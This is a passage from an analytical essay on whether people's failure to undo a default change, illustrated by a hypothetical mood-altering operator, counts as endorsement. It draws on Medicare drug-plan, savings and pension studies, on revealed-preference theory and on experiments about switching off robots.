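The programme assigned the new plans at random, so some members got a plan that covered all their drugs and others got one that covered few of them. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues measured a plan's fit as the share of a person's previous prescriptions that it covered, then ranked the plans open to each person by fit and divided them into fifths. How ill or careful people were did not affect their chance of getting a plan from any given fifth.

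People who drew one of their worst-fitting plans cut their drug spending by 12.6%, against 4.3% for everyone else who faced reassignment. Yet Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that only 7.3% of the people in the worst-fitting fifth made an active choice by the end of the year, compared with 5.0% in the best-fitting fifth, a difference of 2.3 points. (These figures are relative to members just below the line, who hardly ever switched, so they are close to the actual rates.)

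Suppose a good fit stands in for endorsement. Over a year, 95.0% of people in the best-fitting plans stay silent, compared with 92.7% in the worst-fitting ones, so the likelihood ratio is 95.0 ÷ 92.7, or about 1.02. If we had thought a member equally likely to have a good plan or a bad one, a year of silence would raise the chance of a good one from 50% to 50.6%. Even an active choice against the plan is weak evidence, favoring a bad fit by only about 1.5 to 1.

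Most people may have had too little at stake to bother choosing a plan, so the study repeated the comparison for people whose available plans differed most in fit. The table shows how much more these people lost in the worst-fitting fifth than in the best-fitting fifth, and how often each group made an active choice.

| Members | Extra drug spending lost per year | Active choice, worst fit | Active choice, best fit | Likelihood ratio of silence |
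|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $396 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 1.02 |
| Half with the largest differences | $863 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.05 |
| Quarter with the largest differences | $1,004 | 8.3% | 4.0% | 1.05 |
| Tenth with the largest differences | $1,112 | 7.6% | 3.4% | 1.05 |

In the bottom row, the people in the worst-fitting plans consumed about 30% less medication, yet over 92% of them made no active choice. The rate of active choice barely rose over the year, even though they had presumably learned at the pharmacy that their plan didn't cover their prescriptions.

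But fit is only a proxy for endorsement. A woman whose plan drops her usual blood-pressure pill may be happy with the substitute, since plans must cover at least two drugs of each type. A man whose plan fits perfectly may never have opened the letter, and so never have judged the plan. Each group therefore contains both endorsers and non-endorsers, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 30% of people in the worst-fitting plans did not endorse them, against 10% in the best-fitting plans. For that 20-point difference to produce the 2.3-point difference in active choice, about 15% of non-endorsers and 4% of endorsers would have to act. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.14 and would raise a 50% chance of endorsement to 53%. That is stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.02, but still weak. We don't know the true shares, because nobody asked these people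 what they thought of their plans.

### Friction or fluctuating attention

Economists usually explain passivity by friction. Choosing a plan takes time and effort, so a person does it only when the gain outweighs the trouble. If her best available plan is worth v* to her, her default plan is worth v, and the effort of choosing is equivalent to losing c, she acts when v* − v is greater than c. On this account, people with more to lose should act more often, and a person's silence would imply that her default is at most c worse than her best available plan.

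Alternatively, attention may depend on things that have little to do with the stakes, such as an advertisement, a conversation, a habit or a mistaken belief about how the system works. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues call this "mental gaps". This explanation does not limit how much a person could lose by not paying attention.

The flat response to plan fit counts against friction but doesn't refute it, because friction might be tiny for a few people and enormous for the rest. Among the tenth of members whose plans differed most, those assigned the worst-fitting plans lost about $1,112 a year, and returning to the old plan would have cost them at most $72. If a lost dollar of drugs is worth a dollar to the patient, friction explains the 92.4% who did nothing only if they found choosing more trouble than $1,040 was worth. Another 3.4% acted even when they had nothing to gain, so choosing must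 have been no trouble for them, which leaves only 4.2% in between. The authors find such a split implausible, though they can't rule it out. By comparison, Choukhmane can fit the behaviour of pension savers with a switching cost of about $250.

This also suggests how researchers make large errors when they infer preferences from inaction. An earlier health insurance study by Benjamin Handel used how much people gave up by staying to estimate the average yearly cost of switching at $2,032. If people never considered what they were losing, the figure does not measure how much they minded switching.

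The researchers then tested whether the same person behaves consistently over time. If friction is a fixed trait, almost everyone should either always choose or never choose, and only about 4.2% should choose on some occasions and not others. The researchers used plans that closed down. All members of a closing plan face random reassignment, including those who had picked it themselves, so they could see whether each person chose actively on two occasions.

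The sample had 32,852 people in 84 plans that were closing. After the closure, 7.7% of those who had landed in their plan by default made an active choice, compared with 25.6% of those who had originally picked it. Overall, 26.5% chose on one occasion but not the other, about six times the share expected if friction were fixed. In a simple statistical model, lasting differences between people explained about a third of the variation in attention, and passing changes within the same person explained the rest.

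The test only rules out friction that stays constant. People might still have bouts of exhaustion during which any paperwork is too much. The researchers reply that people would have to be exhausted often and severely enough to ignore losses worth hundreds of dollars, and that this would be very hard to distinguish from random attention. They also concede that people might respond to larger threats, such as a heavy fine or prison. Their subjects were older, poorer and sicker than average. In Afghanistan, Blumenstock and colleagues attributed the default effect mainly to a bias towards the present and to the mental effort of thinking through savings scenarios, which is closer to friction. So the explanation for inertia probably varies between settings, and so does how much we can infer from someone's failure to opt out.

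If attention comes and goes at random, each additional year of silence should add some evidence of endorsement, as it might in Ben's case. The Part D records offer little support for this. Among new members in New York and Texas, those taking more drugs were somewhat more likely to make an active choice in the first year, but over the next four years they were no more likely than the others to start choosing.

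### From insurance to moods

The insurance results make it quite believable that more than 90% of people who don't endorse the mood change would stay silent. The members in the worst-fitting plans had lost something they had been using, could easily get it back, and had a new chance to do so every month. The results also suggest that people don't always object to a bad outcome, so the operator shouldn't be sure that they would have pressed the button if the new mood were doing them much harm.

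People with a mood button are in some respects better placed to undo a change than these patients. They all know what the button does, whereas Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suspect that some members didn't know they could switch plans or that plans cover different drugs. Those members hardly had an undo option. Pressing a button is also simpler than comparing nine lists of drugs, though going back to a familiar plan was fairly simple too. And people feel their mood all day, but mostly think about their insurance plan at the pharmacy. The employees who turned down automatic pension increases show that people can be quick to reverse a change they notice. For these reasons, the silence rate among non-endorsers might be below 90%.

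But a change of mood can also make people more likely to keep an arrangement, in a way that a change of insurance mostly can't. A person on a poor drug plan still wants her old prescriptions. Her inertia is ordinary, except perhaps in a few patients who lost a drug, such as an antidepressant, that had helped them cope with paperwork. Carla's inertia comes from the mood change itself. We therefore can't use the Part D figures to estimate how often people like her would press undo, even if the two cases matched in every other way.

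The researchers could also measure how well a plan suited each patient, whether or not she complained, by comparing the plan's list of drugs with the prescriptions she had filled before the move. An operator that changes people's moods has no obvious equivalent. It could record what people said about their old mood before the change, but to find out whether the new one suits them better, it would probably have to ask people whose judgement it has already altered.

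## Why do people stay, and which of the reasons are endorsement?

Anna kept her new mood because she had thought about it and wanted it. Ben never got round to thinking about it, and Carla's new mood stopped her from caring. People also stay because undoing a change takes effort, they keep putting it off, they are attached to what they have now, they take the default as advice, they might not be able to change back, or they don't want to offend someone. Only a few of these reasons amount to endorsement. An operator can partly tell them apart by making the undo button easier to use, sending a reminder or changing the default, since people with different reasons should react differently.

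### Not noticing, and the effort of switching

Someone who has forgotten the undo button has made no judgement about the change, so not pressing it isn't endorsement. If she dislikes the change, a reminder should prompt her to press, but an easier button won't help because she isn't thinking about it. Another person may remember the button but find it too much trouble to use. She needs an easier button, not a reminder. She hasn't endorsed the change either, though if she has weighed it against the trouble of undoing it, she can't dislike it much more than that trouble.

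In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two reasons among members of the American drug insurance programme who get no low-income subsidy. They choose among about 50 plans and can switch once a year. Members who do nothing normally stay in their current plan, and only about one in ten switches in a given year.

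Their model has two stages. A member first either pays attention or doesn't, depending on what has already happened to her, such as a rise in her own plan's premium. She compares the plans on offer only if she is paying attention, so a rival plan's price can't affect her until then. If people react to bad news about their own plan but ignore large savings elsewhere, that is a sign of inattention. The researchers also used people who had no default plan, mostly newcomers to the programme, whose choices show what members want from a plan when they can't simply do nothing.

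By these estimates, a member with a default plan had only a 32% chance of paying attention in a given year. A $100 rise in her annual premium raised the chance by 10.4 points. Running into the "coverage gap", a band of spending in which many plans paid nothing, raised it by 14.8 points if her plan didn't cover the gap. Developing a chronic illness that needed expensive drugs did not raise it, although that is when a different plan might have helped her most.

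Even members who were comparing plans were 30 points more likely to choose their current plan than an otherwise identical one, so inattention wasn't the only reason people stayed. Heiss and colleagues treat this as a switching cost and leave its sources to future research. That cost may include paperwork, but also attachment to the old plan or caution about a new one.

The estimated switching cost depends heavily on the model. It is more than $1,000 if the model attributes all inertia to switching costs and about $660 if it allows for inattention, while the average premium was only about $550 a year. In the fullest model, the cost is close to zero for the most careful members but averages about three times the $1,000 estimate for the quarter of members with the highest costs. That average, like Handel's earlier estimate from health insurance, probably includes inattention that the model counts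 as a cost.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if everyone had to pay attention, or if switching costs vanished. In Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2016), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, forced attention raised the yearly switching rate from 11% to 69%, while removing switching costs raised it only to 19.5%. The 2019 version lets switching costs vary with how careful a person is. In that version, the two changes have similar effects, and both leave the switching rate far below 69%. The data therefore don't establish how much of the inertia is due to inattention.

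People can also have both reasons at once. Suppose a third of those who dislike a change notice the undo button in a given year, and a third of those who notice it press it. Then one in nine presses it. Reminding everyone would raise this to one in three, and so would making the button easy for everyone to press, but either measure alone would leave two-thirds of these people with a change they dislike. An operator who sends a reminder and gets a modest response therefore can't conclude that everyone else is content.

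Forcing people to pay attention doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In the 2019 simulations, it cut overspending (how much more a member spends than she would in her cheapest plan) by almost 10% on average and by about 22% among the most careful members. The least careful members saved nothing, and some people ended up in worse plans.

Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers (2015), in *Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D*, report more favorable results for a similar group. Half of the people who enrolled between 2006 and 2009 had left their original plan by January 2010, some by leaving this part of the market. People switched more when their plan became expensive compared with the alternatives, and switchers saved more than $1 billion in total. Staying was therefore probably better evidence of a suitable plan in this group than among the low-income members in the harm test.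 But Ketcham and colleagues also found that people responded less to costs the longer they had been in the market, and Heiss and colleagues found that attention fell by about 0.8 points with each year of membership.

The two studies of Part D don't suggest that having more options keeps people from switching. Ketcham and colleagues say that more options can make people stay put, citing a laboratory experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, whose 1988 paper is the classic work on status quo bias. The experiment increased the number of options from two to four. In Part D, however, each extra plan costing within $300 of a member's cheapest option made her 0.6 percentage points more likely to switch. Expensive extra plans did not have this effect.

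### Putting it off

A person can know about the button, dislike the change, think the effort worthwhile and still never press. Economists explain this by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens today. Blumenstock and colleagues use a model based on work by O'Donoghue and Rabin in 1999. Let v be the benefit of switching, which always comes later, c the effort, and β the weight, below 1 for a present-biased person, that she gives to anything that isn't happening today. Then

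value of switching today = βv − c

value of switching on a later day = βv − βc

A person gives less weight to future effort than to effort today, so switching later looks better to her than switching now, unless she would lose enough by waiting.

Suppose a woman would gain 1 point of well-being a day from having her old mood back, and deciding to undo the intervention would take a one-time effort of 10 points. Her β is 0.7. If she waits until tomorrow, she loses a day's benefit, which she counts as 0.7, but the effort feels like 7 instead of 10. Waiting seems 2.3 points better to her, so she waits, intending to do it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same. After a year she has lost 365 points to avoid an effort of 10. If she could foresee this, she would compare acting now with never acting, and undo the intervention at once.

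She has already decided against the change, so her silence isn't endorsement. A reminder won't do much because she hasn't forgotten, but making the decision easier could have a large effect. If the effort fell from 10 points to 2, she would press undo today.

### An account that employees got by lottery

Blumenstock and colleagues tested several of these reasons on the same people in a savings experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. An open lottery set each employee's starting contribution at either 5% of salary or nothing. A separate draw decided whether the firm would add nothing, 25% or 50% to what the employee had saved after six months. Employees could change their contribution to anything from 0% to 10% by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message.

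After two months, 39% of the employees who started at a savings rate of zero with a 50% bonus on offer were still saving nothing. Among those who started at 5% with no bonus, 36% were still saving exactly 5%. These employees stayed at the rate the lottery had assigned them, whether that meant giving up a bonus or locking away part of their pay without one.

Forgetfulness explains little of this. Every payday, a text message told employees how much of their salary had gone into the account. Halfway through the trial, the researchers sent a random group of employees another message with their current rate and the number to call to change it. Only 2.7% changed their contribution that day or the next. Regular phone surveys about the account had even less effect. In one survey, 87% of employees said they fully understood the account, and over 70% knew they could change their rate by phoning human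 resources. Up to three in ten may not have known how, so they hardly had a real option to change it.

Employees could switch by text message, which took little effort, but working out how much to save apparently took more. The researchers had human resources offer a random half of the remaining employees a phone consultation, and 11.5% of those offered one changed their contribution, nearly all of them upwards. Of the 54 who changed, 47 had asked the adviser to calculate what they would save at different rates. People who asked for the calculation may already have been leaning towards a change, but the offer was random and raised switching by about 9 percentage points. Even so, nearly nine in ten of those offered a consultation did not change their contribution.

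To measure present bias, the researchers had employees choose between sums of money at different dates. Employees near the most present-biased end of the scale were about 9 percentage points more likely to be on their default after two months than those near the other end, but the measure explains only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. Employees were also slightly more likely to accept a consultation in a week's time than an immediate one (79% against 73%), though that difference could be chance. Present bias seems to be one of several reasons people stay.

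The mood button is even easier to use than Roshan's text message, but a person still has to work out whether she wants her old mood back. That is probably harder than choosing a savings rate, and no adviser can calculate the answer for her.

### Staying on purpose

Some people stay because they take the default as advice. A patient who leaves her electrodes at three volts because her neurologist chose that setting is relying on his judgement instead of her own. This is partly endorsement, since she has a reason to think the setting is good for her, but the strength of that reason depends on his judgement. Reminding her that she can change the setting, or making it easier to change, should not affect her choice. If he changed the default, she would probably accept the new setting.

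Blumenstock and colleagues could largely rule out that people stayed because they took the default as advice, which Madrian and Shea had suspected in American pensions, because everyone at Roshan knew that a lottery had set the rates. Of 472 employees, only 6 actively chose the 5% rate, while most who opted in went straight to 10%. Yet the default effect was about as large as in richer countries. They couldn't rule it out completely, because in the final survey a quarter of employees doubted or weren't sure that the lottery for bonuses was random. Still, a default can evidently have a large effect when hardly anyone takes it as advice. In the mood case, people know that the operator raised their mood on purpose, so some will assume that it had good reasons.

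Attachment to the status quo is harder to isolate. The Californian electricity customers are the closest example, because they had all noticed the choice and could tick any box equally easily, yet most still chose the service they already had. Their choice is partly endorsement, because they did compare the options, but it is better evidence of which service they started with than of which was better for them.

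Staying out of caution can look just like staying out of attachment. A person knows more about her present state than about the alternative, and Ketcham and colleagues note that experience can widen this gap. They quote Samuelson and Zeckhauser's observation that someone who understands her current plan might sensibly compare it with only a few of the others. The current plan then has an advantage even though she has made no mistake.

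People have more reason to leave a change in place when undoing it is final. Suppose one of the 970 thinks there is a 40% chance that she would be better off by 10 points with her old mood and a 60% chance that she would be worse off by 10. If pressing undo is final, she expects to lose 2 points by pressing, so she sensibly leaves it alone. If she can try the old mood for a fortnight and return to the new one, and would lose only 1 point from a disappointing trial, she expects to gain 3.4 points, so she would press. When she doesn't press a final undo, she endorses the change only in the sense that she judges it too risky to reverse. Another person might not press even though she thinks she would probably be happier with her old mood, if she thinks the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

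Finally, some people stay because they like the change, which is endorsement only if they have considered the alternative. Two months into the Roshan trial, the researchers asked a random half of the employees why they had or hadn't changed their contributions. Satisfaction with the default was one of the three most common reasons for staying. The other two were being unable to save and not wanting to take part, which presumably came mostly from people whose default was zero.

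### What the employees did when the trial ended

After six months, Roshan stopped the bonuses and required every employee to say whether to continue paying part of their salary into the account. Nobody could forget to answer or put it off, and saying yes took the same effort as saying no. Overall, 45% chose to save. Among employees who had started at zero with no bonus, only 1 of 161 had signed up during the first two pay periods, but about 34% said yes when they had to answer. Some had probably changed their minds in the meantime. Others must have been willing to save from the start or nearly so, which means their inaction was not a refusal.

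The lottery also still affected the answers. Half of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. The 5% group was more likely to say that they had enough money to save (71% against 64%) and that the account had changed their desire to save (63% against 54%). About 93% of both groups described themselves as happy overall. Participation dropped steeply once the bonuses stopped, but the 5% group still had larger balances two years after the trial began.

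Blumenstock and colleagues think that saving by default taught some employees that they could afford it. Before the trial, employees had said that saving was important but that they didn't have enough money. If so, those who chose to continue had experienced both saving and not saving and judged that the arrangement should stay, which is endorsement. But a person who is already contributing may also agree to continue because contributing is now normal for her, and approval of an unchosen change often grows with time. The survey answers fit the first explanation better but don't rule out the second.

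### Reluctance to switch something off

A person may also leave an undo option unused because using it feels unkind. A patient might not want to disappoint the surgeon who fitted her electrodes, and people may feel something similar towards a machine. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises several experiments on switching off robots. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found that people hesitated more before switching off a robot that had been intelligent and pleasant than one that had been less so. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to leave a robot on when it protested emotionally. Őrsi and colleagues (2024) found that people with a positive attitude to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

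Oberlender and Erel then studied what happens when people switch a robot off. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned towards them and nodded as if interested. A researcher then asked each student to turn it off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as robots usually do. For the others, the arm folded slowly inwards before the power went off. After the collapse, 17 of 20 students described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying", compared with 3 of 20 after the slow fold. The second group also rated the robot as more intelligent and somewhat more likeable.

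This experiment suggests that the way a machine shuts down can make a person feel bad about turning it off, even after two minutes with an arm that has no face. Everyone pressed the button when the researcher asked, and the study didn't measure hesitation, so it doesn't show that people refuse to press it. But someone who expected to feel that way again might leave the next machine on.

Social reluctance isn't endorsement, since someone can dislike what a system does to her and still not want to reject it. But it is easy to mistake for endorsement, because people who feel warmly towards a system are probably both more reluctant to stop it and more likely to approve of what it does. A reminder from the system itself could strengthen the reluctance. In the mood case, some people who stay out of reluctance might press a button that worked privately, with no message from the system.

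### What each reason predicts

For each reason, the table gives the expected reaction of a person who has only that reason. The operator reverses the default by announcing that the new mood will end on a certain date unless the person asks to keep it.

| Reason for not pressing undo | Is it endorsement? | If undoing becomes easier | If she is reminded | If the default is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
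| Not noticing or forgetting | No | No change | She presses if she dislikes the mood | The mood ends |
| Effort | No, though it limits how much she can dislike the mood | She presses | Little change | The mood ends, unless she values it more than the effort of asking |
| Putting it off | No | She presses once the effort is small enough | Little change | The mood ends |
| Social reluctance | No | Little change, unless she can undo it privately | No change, or more reluctance | The mood ends, and she has offended nobody |
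| Default as advice | Partly | No change | No change | The mood ends, because she follows the new default |
| Attachment to the present state | Partly | No change | No change | She asks to keep the mood |
| Caution about changing back | Partly | She tries undoing it if she can return | No change | She asks to keep the mood |
| Real liking | Yes, if she has considered the alternative | No change | No change | She asks to keep the mood |

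Reversing the default separates people who want the new mood, for whatever reason, from those who only tolerate it. But it can be harsh, because Ben might lose a mood he would have chosen to keep if he had thought about it. It also can't distinguish liking from attachment, because people who have just become used to their new mood would ask to keep it too.

Carla doesn't fit any single row because the change could have given her more than one of these reasons. If it drained her initiative, every decision now takes more effort, and she might let the new mood end as passively as she kept it. There is some sign of this in the drug insurance data, where Heiss and colleagues found that people diagnosed with depression were about one percentage point less likely to pay attention to their choice of plan. If the change left her energy intact and removed only her objection to it, she would ask to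 keep the mood, and her request would look the same as Anna's.

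## Can preferences be recovered when choices follow the default?

If an operator reverses the default for only some people, it gets a second figure to compare with the silence rate. Economists have worked out how much one can infer about people's preferences from the two figures. To do so, they had to weaken the theory of revealed preference, which in its simplest form assumes that people prefer whatever they choose.

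Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, illustrate the problem with an invented internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. If the company needs customers' permission first, 40% give it. If it can use the data unless they object, 65% don't object. So at least 25% of customers would choose differently depending on the policy. Unless the default changes how much they value their privacy, one of their two choices is wrong for them, and we can't tell which from these figures.

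### Which choices to trust

Older theories of choice used preferences to explain choices, whereas revealed preference theory starts with the choices. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, the theory treats a preference as a formal description of what people choose, without reference to their motives. The economist Amartya Sen was an early critic of this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking at something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

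An employee might stay out of a pension if she had to sign up, but stay in if her firm enrolled her. These choices are consistent if she sees a pension her employer arranged as a different thing from one she has to arrange herself. We can call her inconsistent only if we first decide that this difference doesn't matter to her, and we can't learn that from her choices. Sen's argument also applies to people whose choices look consistent. A patient might leave her electrodes on whatever the default because she doesn't want to disappoint her surgeon. We would have to know her motive to see that she isn't keen on the stimulation.

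In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use people's choices to judge what is good for them, but set aside choices that change with certain features of the situation. These are features that shouldn't affect how an outsider judges the result, such as the prominence of a default. Goldin and Reck call them frames. On Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. A woman who would ask for the raised mood if she didn't have it, and keep it if she did, prefers it by this rule. Ben would neither ask for it nor undo it, so the rule doesn't rank his two moods.

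Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. If a person picks an option under any frame that counts, the rule also never rates another available option as an improvement. Among rules with this second property, theirs ranks the most pairs of options, but it often cannot rank two options at all. Nearly all the Medicare members who were assigned drug plans at random followed the default, whether it was to stay or to move, so the rule would rank the old and new plans for hardly any of them.

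Somebody still has to decide what counts as a frame, meaning a feature of the act of choosing rather than of the option chosen. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. If he has to give her a red car or a green one, he can sensibly ask which she would pick, because the colour means the same whoever decides. But "the box already ticked on my form" means nothing once the planner fills in the form, so the tick is part of the frame. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. They also allow analysts to discard choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but would like them to state their reasons.

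Goldin and Reck object that researchers usually see each person's choice under only one default, so they can't tell whose choices would change under another. If researchers trust only choices that stay the same whatever the default, they also learn nothing about the preferences of people swayed by the default, although the operator's choice of default matters most for those people.

### People who go against the default

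Goldin and Reck's own method needs only one choice from each person, but it rests on four assumptions.

They assume that the frame doesn't change what people want. If someone picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season isn't a frame, because it changes which of the two the person would enjoy. Having to fill in an extra form can be a frame, provided the nuisance doesn't change how much the person wants the option itself.

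The two groups given different defaults must also be alike in how they would choose, which random assignment ensures.

The next assumption is that a person who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers it. This limits revealed preference to consistent choosers. The assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every default. Someone who always takes a small sum today over a larger one tomorrow, whichever option the form preselects, counts as preferring the small sum even if she regrets it every time.

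Finally, the default has to pull everyone it affects in the same direction, so that no customer would share her data when sharing is not the default but opt out when it is.

If all this holds, anyone who goes against the default is a consistent chooser. A customer who gives permission when she could have done nothing would also have left sharing on, so she wants to share. A customer who objects when sharing is the default would not have given permission either. Since the two groups are alike, the people who opt in under one policy and those who opt out under the other together represent all the consistent choosers, which gives:

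share of consistent choosers who want an option = share who choose it when it is not the default ÷ (that share + share who reject it when it is)

In the privacy example, 40% opt in under one policy and 35% opt out under the other. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 40 ÷ 75, or 53%, of them want to share. The other 25% follow the default under either policy. The proportion of all customers who want to share is therefore between 40%, if none of that 25% want to, and 65%, if all of them do. The four assumptions don't narrow this range.

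If the assumption about direction fails and some customers do the opposite of whatever the form suggests, the 53% is only a minimum for the consistent choosers, and the share of all customers who want to share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Goldin and Reck also show that most people could then choose one option under both defaults even though most prefer the other.

Researchers can learn more about the swayed customers by changing how well people choose without changing what they want, for example by simplifying the privacy controls or giving people more time. Goldin and Reck add such a change to their example, again with invented figures:

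| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opt in when sharing is not the default | 40% | 45% |
| Stay in when sharing is the default | 65% | 50% |
| Choose consistently | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who want to share | 53% | 47% |

The change makes another 20% of customers consistent, and only a quarter of them want to share. The proportion of all customers who want to share must now lie between 45% and 50%, so the slim majority in favour came from leaving out people who mostly opposed sharing. The operator of the mood button could try the same thing by making the button easier to press.

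### How many silent employees wanted a pension?

Goldin and Reck then applied the method to 9,887 employees of the company that Madrian and Shea had studied, where 49.1% enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9% stayed in when the firm enrolled them. Adding the 14.1% who opted out to the 49.1% who signed up gives 63.2% who were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those wanted to be in the pension. The other 36.8% of employees followed the default.

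The employees swayed by the default seem to have been a mix of people who wanted the pension and people who didn't, but they were less keen on it overall than the others. Employees in groups that chose more consistently were also more likely to want the pension. Those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

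Estimating how much less keen the swayed employees were requires a further assumption. If swayed and consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences, 70.9% of the swayed employees wanted the pension. If people instead follow the default because they have little to gain by acting, the estimate is 56.1%, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. Both estimates are majorities, though below 77.7%.

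So when employees had to sign up, many of those who stayed silent probably wanted the pension. Out of 1,000 employees, 509 would not have enrolled. Of those, 261 wanted the pension by the higher estimate, or about half, and 206 by the lower one. On either estimate, an employer who took their silence as a refusal would have been wrong about at least two in five of them. The four assumptions alone don't establish this, because they leave open the possibility that none of the swayed employees wanted the pension.

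The same estimates give a likelihood ratio for silence after automatic enrolment. Of 1,000 employees, 141 opt out. By the higher estimate, another 107 don't want the pension but stay in anyway, so 43% of those who don't want it are silent. The assumptions imply that everyone who wants it stays in, which makes the ratio 100 ÷ 43, or 2.3. An employee's silence would raise the chance that she wants the pension from 75% to 88%. By the lower estimate, the ratio is 1.9 and the chance rises from 69% to 81%. Both ratios are far higher than the 1.02 from the drug plans, though they aren't strictly comparable with it, because the drug-plan figure uses a plan's fit as a stand-in for approval. Wanting the pension is also weaker than endorsing it, since a steady chooser needn't have thought much about the alternatives.

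The assumptions look reasonable for this firm. For instance, the default doesn't seem to have changed what employees wanted by acting as advice. Goldin and Reck point out that employees who had not been enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions towards the new default rate, which they would have done if they had taken it as advice. They are less sure that consistent choices were free of mistakes. The method implies that most employees in all four groups of under-30s earning less than $20,000 preferred to stay out of the pension. These employees may give too much weight to money now, which would make their choices misleading under either default. Or they may have expected to leave within two years, before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contribution. There is some support for the second explanation, because the groups that wanted the pension least were also the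 least likely to be at the firm two years later.

### People who always take the default

This method works only because some people go against the default. Without them, the formula would be zero divided by zero. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2015) ask what an observer could learn in much better conditions, seeing one person choose under every possible frame and knowing exactly how frames affect her choices.

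In one of their examples, a search engine shows a shopper four products, two on each page. She looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is in stock, and takes her favourite from the page in front of her. With A and B on the first page, her choices show that she prefers A to B and C to D, which leaves 6 of the 24 possible rankings. With A and D on the first page, they show that she prefers A to D and C to B. So A and C are her two favourites, and the engine should put them first. The observer still doesn't know which of the two she likes better, but doesn't need to, because she will see both and choose for herself.

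Another shopper is content with either of her two favourites and takes whichever she sees first. The order of the products fully determines her choice between those two, so watching her choose cannot reveal which one she prefers. The same is true of a person who takes whichever of two options a form marks as the default. Benkert and Netzer call this property frame cancellation. An observer can never show from such a person's choices that one default serves her better than another.

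Both shoppers make mistakes because of the order of the products and are easy to confuse, but an observer can help only one of them. Benkert and Netzer note that evidence about how someone decides typically comes from outside her choices, for example from tracking her eyes or her browsing. Even when an observer can learn her preferences, it may take a very long time, because for some ways of deciding he may have to watch her under as many frames as there are possible rankings of the options. There are 24 rankings for four options and over 3.6 million for ten.

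Ben accepts whatever default he is given, so an operator could switch it back and forth for years and learn nothing more about him. The pension estimates for employees swayed by the default avoid this problem by relying on an assumption about how those employees relate to the people who did choose, but nothing Ben does could confirm such an assumption.

Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) notes that some people actively consider their options and choose the default, and that an observer can't distinguish them from people who never considered anything. If Anna wouldn't have bothered to ask for the raised mood, but weighed it carefully once she had it and decided to keep it, the method would count her as swayed by the default, like Ben.

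### When the default changes the chooser

To apply the formula to the mood change, an operator would need two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 people. It would raise the mood of one group and give them the undo button. It would leave the other group's mood unchanged and give them a button to request the raised mood. Suppose 200 people in the untreated group request the raised mood and 30 people in the treated group undo it. Then 20% choose the raised mood when it isn't the default and 3% reject it when it is. The formula gives 20 ÷ (20 + 3), so about 87% of consistent choosers are in favour.

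But suppose the raised mood also removed the wish to reverse it in 300 of the treated people, who would otherwise have pressed undo. Without that effect, 330 people would have pressed instead of 30, and the formula would give 20 ÷ 53, or 38%. The operator sees the same 200 requests and 970 unused buttons either way, so it can't tell which row of this table it is in:

| Treated people who lost the wish to reverse | Presses without that effect | Consistent choosers in favour, without that effect |
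|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 130 | 61% |
| 200 | 230 | 47% |
| 300 | 330 | 38% |

Just 170 people like Carla would be enough to hide an even split. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups alike before the change, and the wish disappears afterwards.

The assumption that the frame doesn't change what people want fails here. A tick on a form can be a pure frame, but the raised mood is both the default and the thing people are judging, and it acts on them while they judge it. Bernheim and Rangel wouldn't treat it as a frame either. They class hunger as a state that matters to a person's welfare, and mention passing moods as another such state. Goldin and Reck's model gives each person one fixed preference throughout, though some formal models in AI research let an intervention change preferences.

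We could keep the assumption by defining what people want as what they wanted before the change. Carla would then still want her old mood, although she no longer acts on that preference. She wouldn't have asked for the new mood and doesn't undo it, so she counts as following the default. On this reading, 87% of consistent choosers do favour the change. But only 230 in every 1,000 people are consistent choosers, partly because the change itself removed 300 objectors from the group. The share of all people who favour the change could be anywhere from 20% to 97%, a range that is correct but almost useless. If the operator assumed that the other 770 people resembled the 230, it would conclude that about 670 of them wanted the raised mood, when at least 300 did not.

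Making the undo button easier to use wouldn't expose the mistake. It can reveal the preferences only of people who start to choose consistently once the button is easier, and Carla wouldn't, because effort isn't what holds her back. The new presses would come from people with ordinary inertia, and the operator might be further reassured by how few there were.

The 300 could also have changed their minds for a good reason. Perhaps they had expected to dislike a brighter mood and found that they liked it. The figures would be the same, but 38% would then understate the support for the change. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict, where a person prefers one thing when she chooses in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because temptation hasn't yet distorted it. Others would trust the later one, because a person can properly appreciate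 a reward only when she is about to have it. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle the matter. Their rule counts both choices, so it would rank neither mood above the other for the 300.

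## What do people do when something interrupts their inertia?

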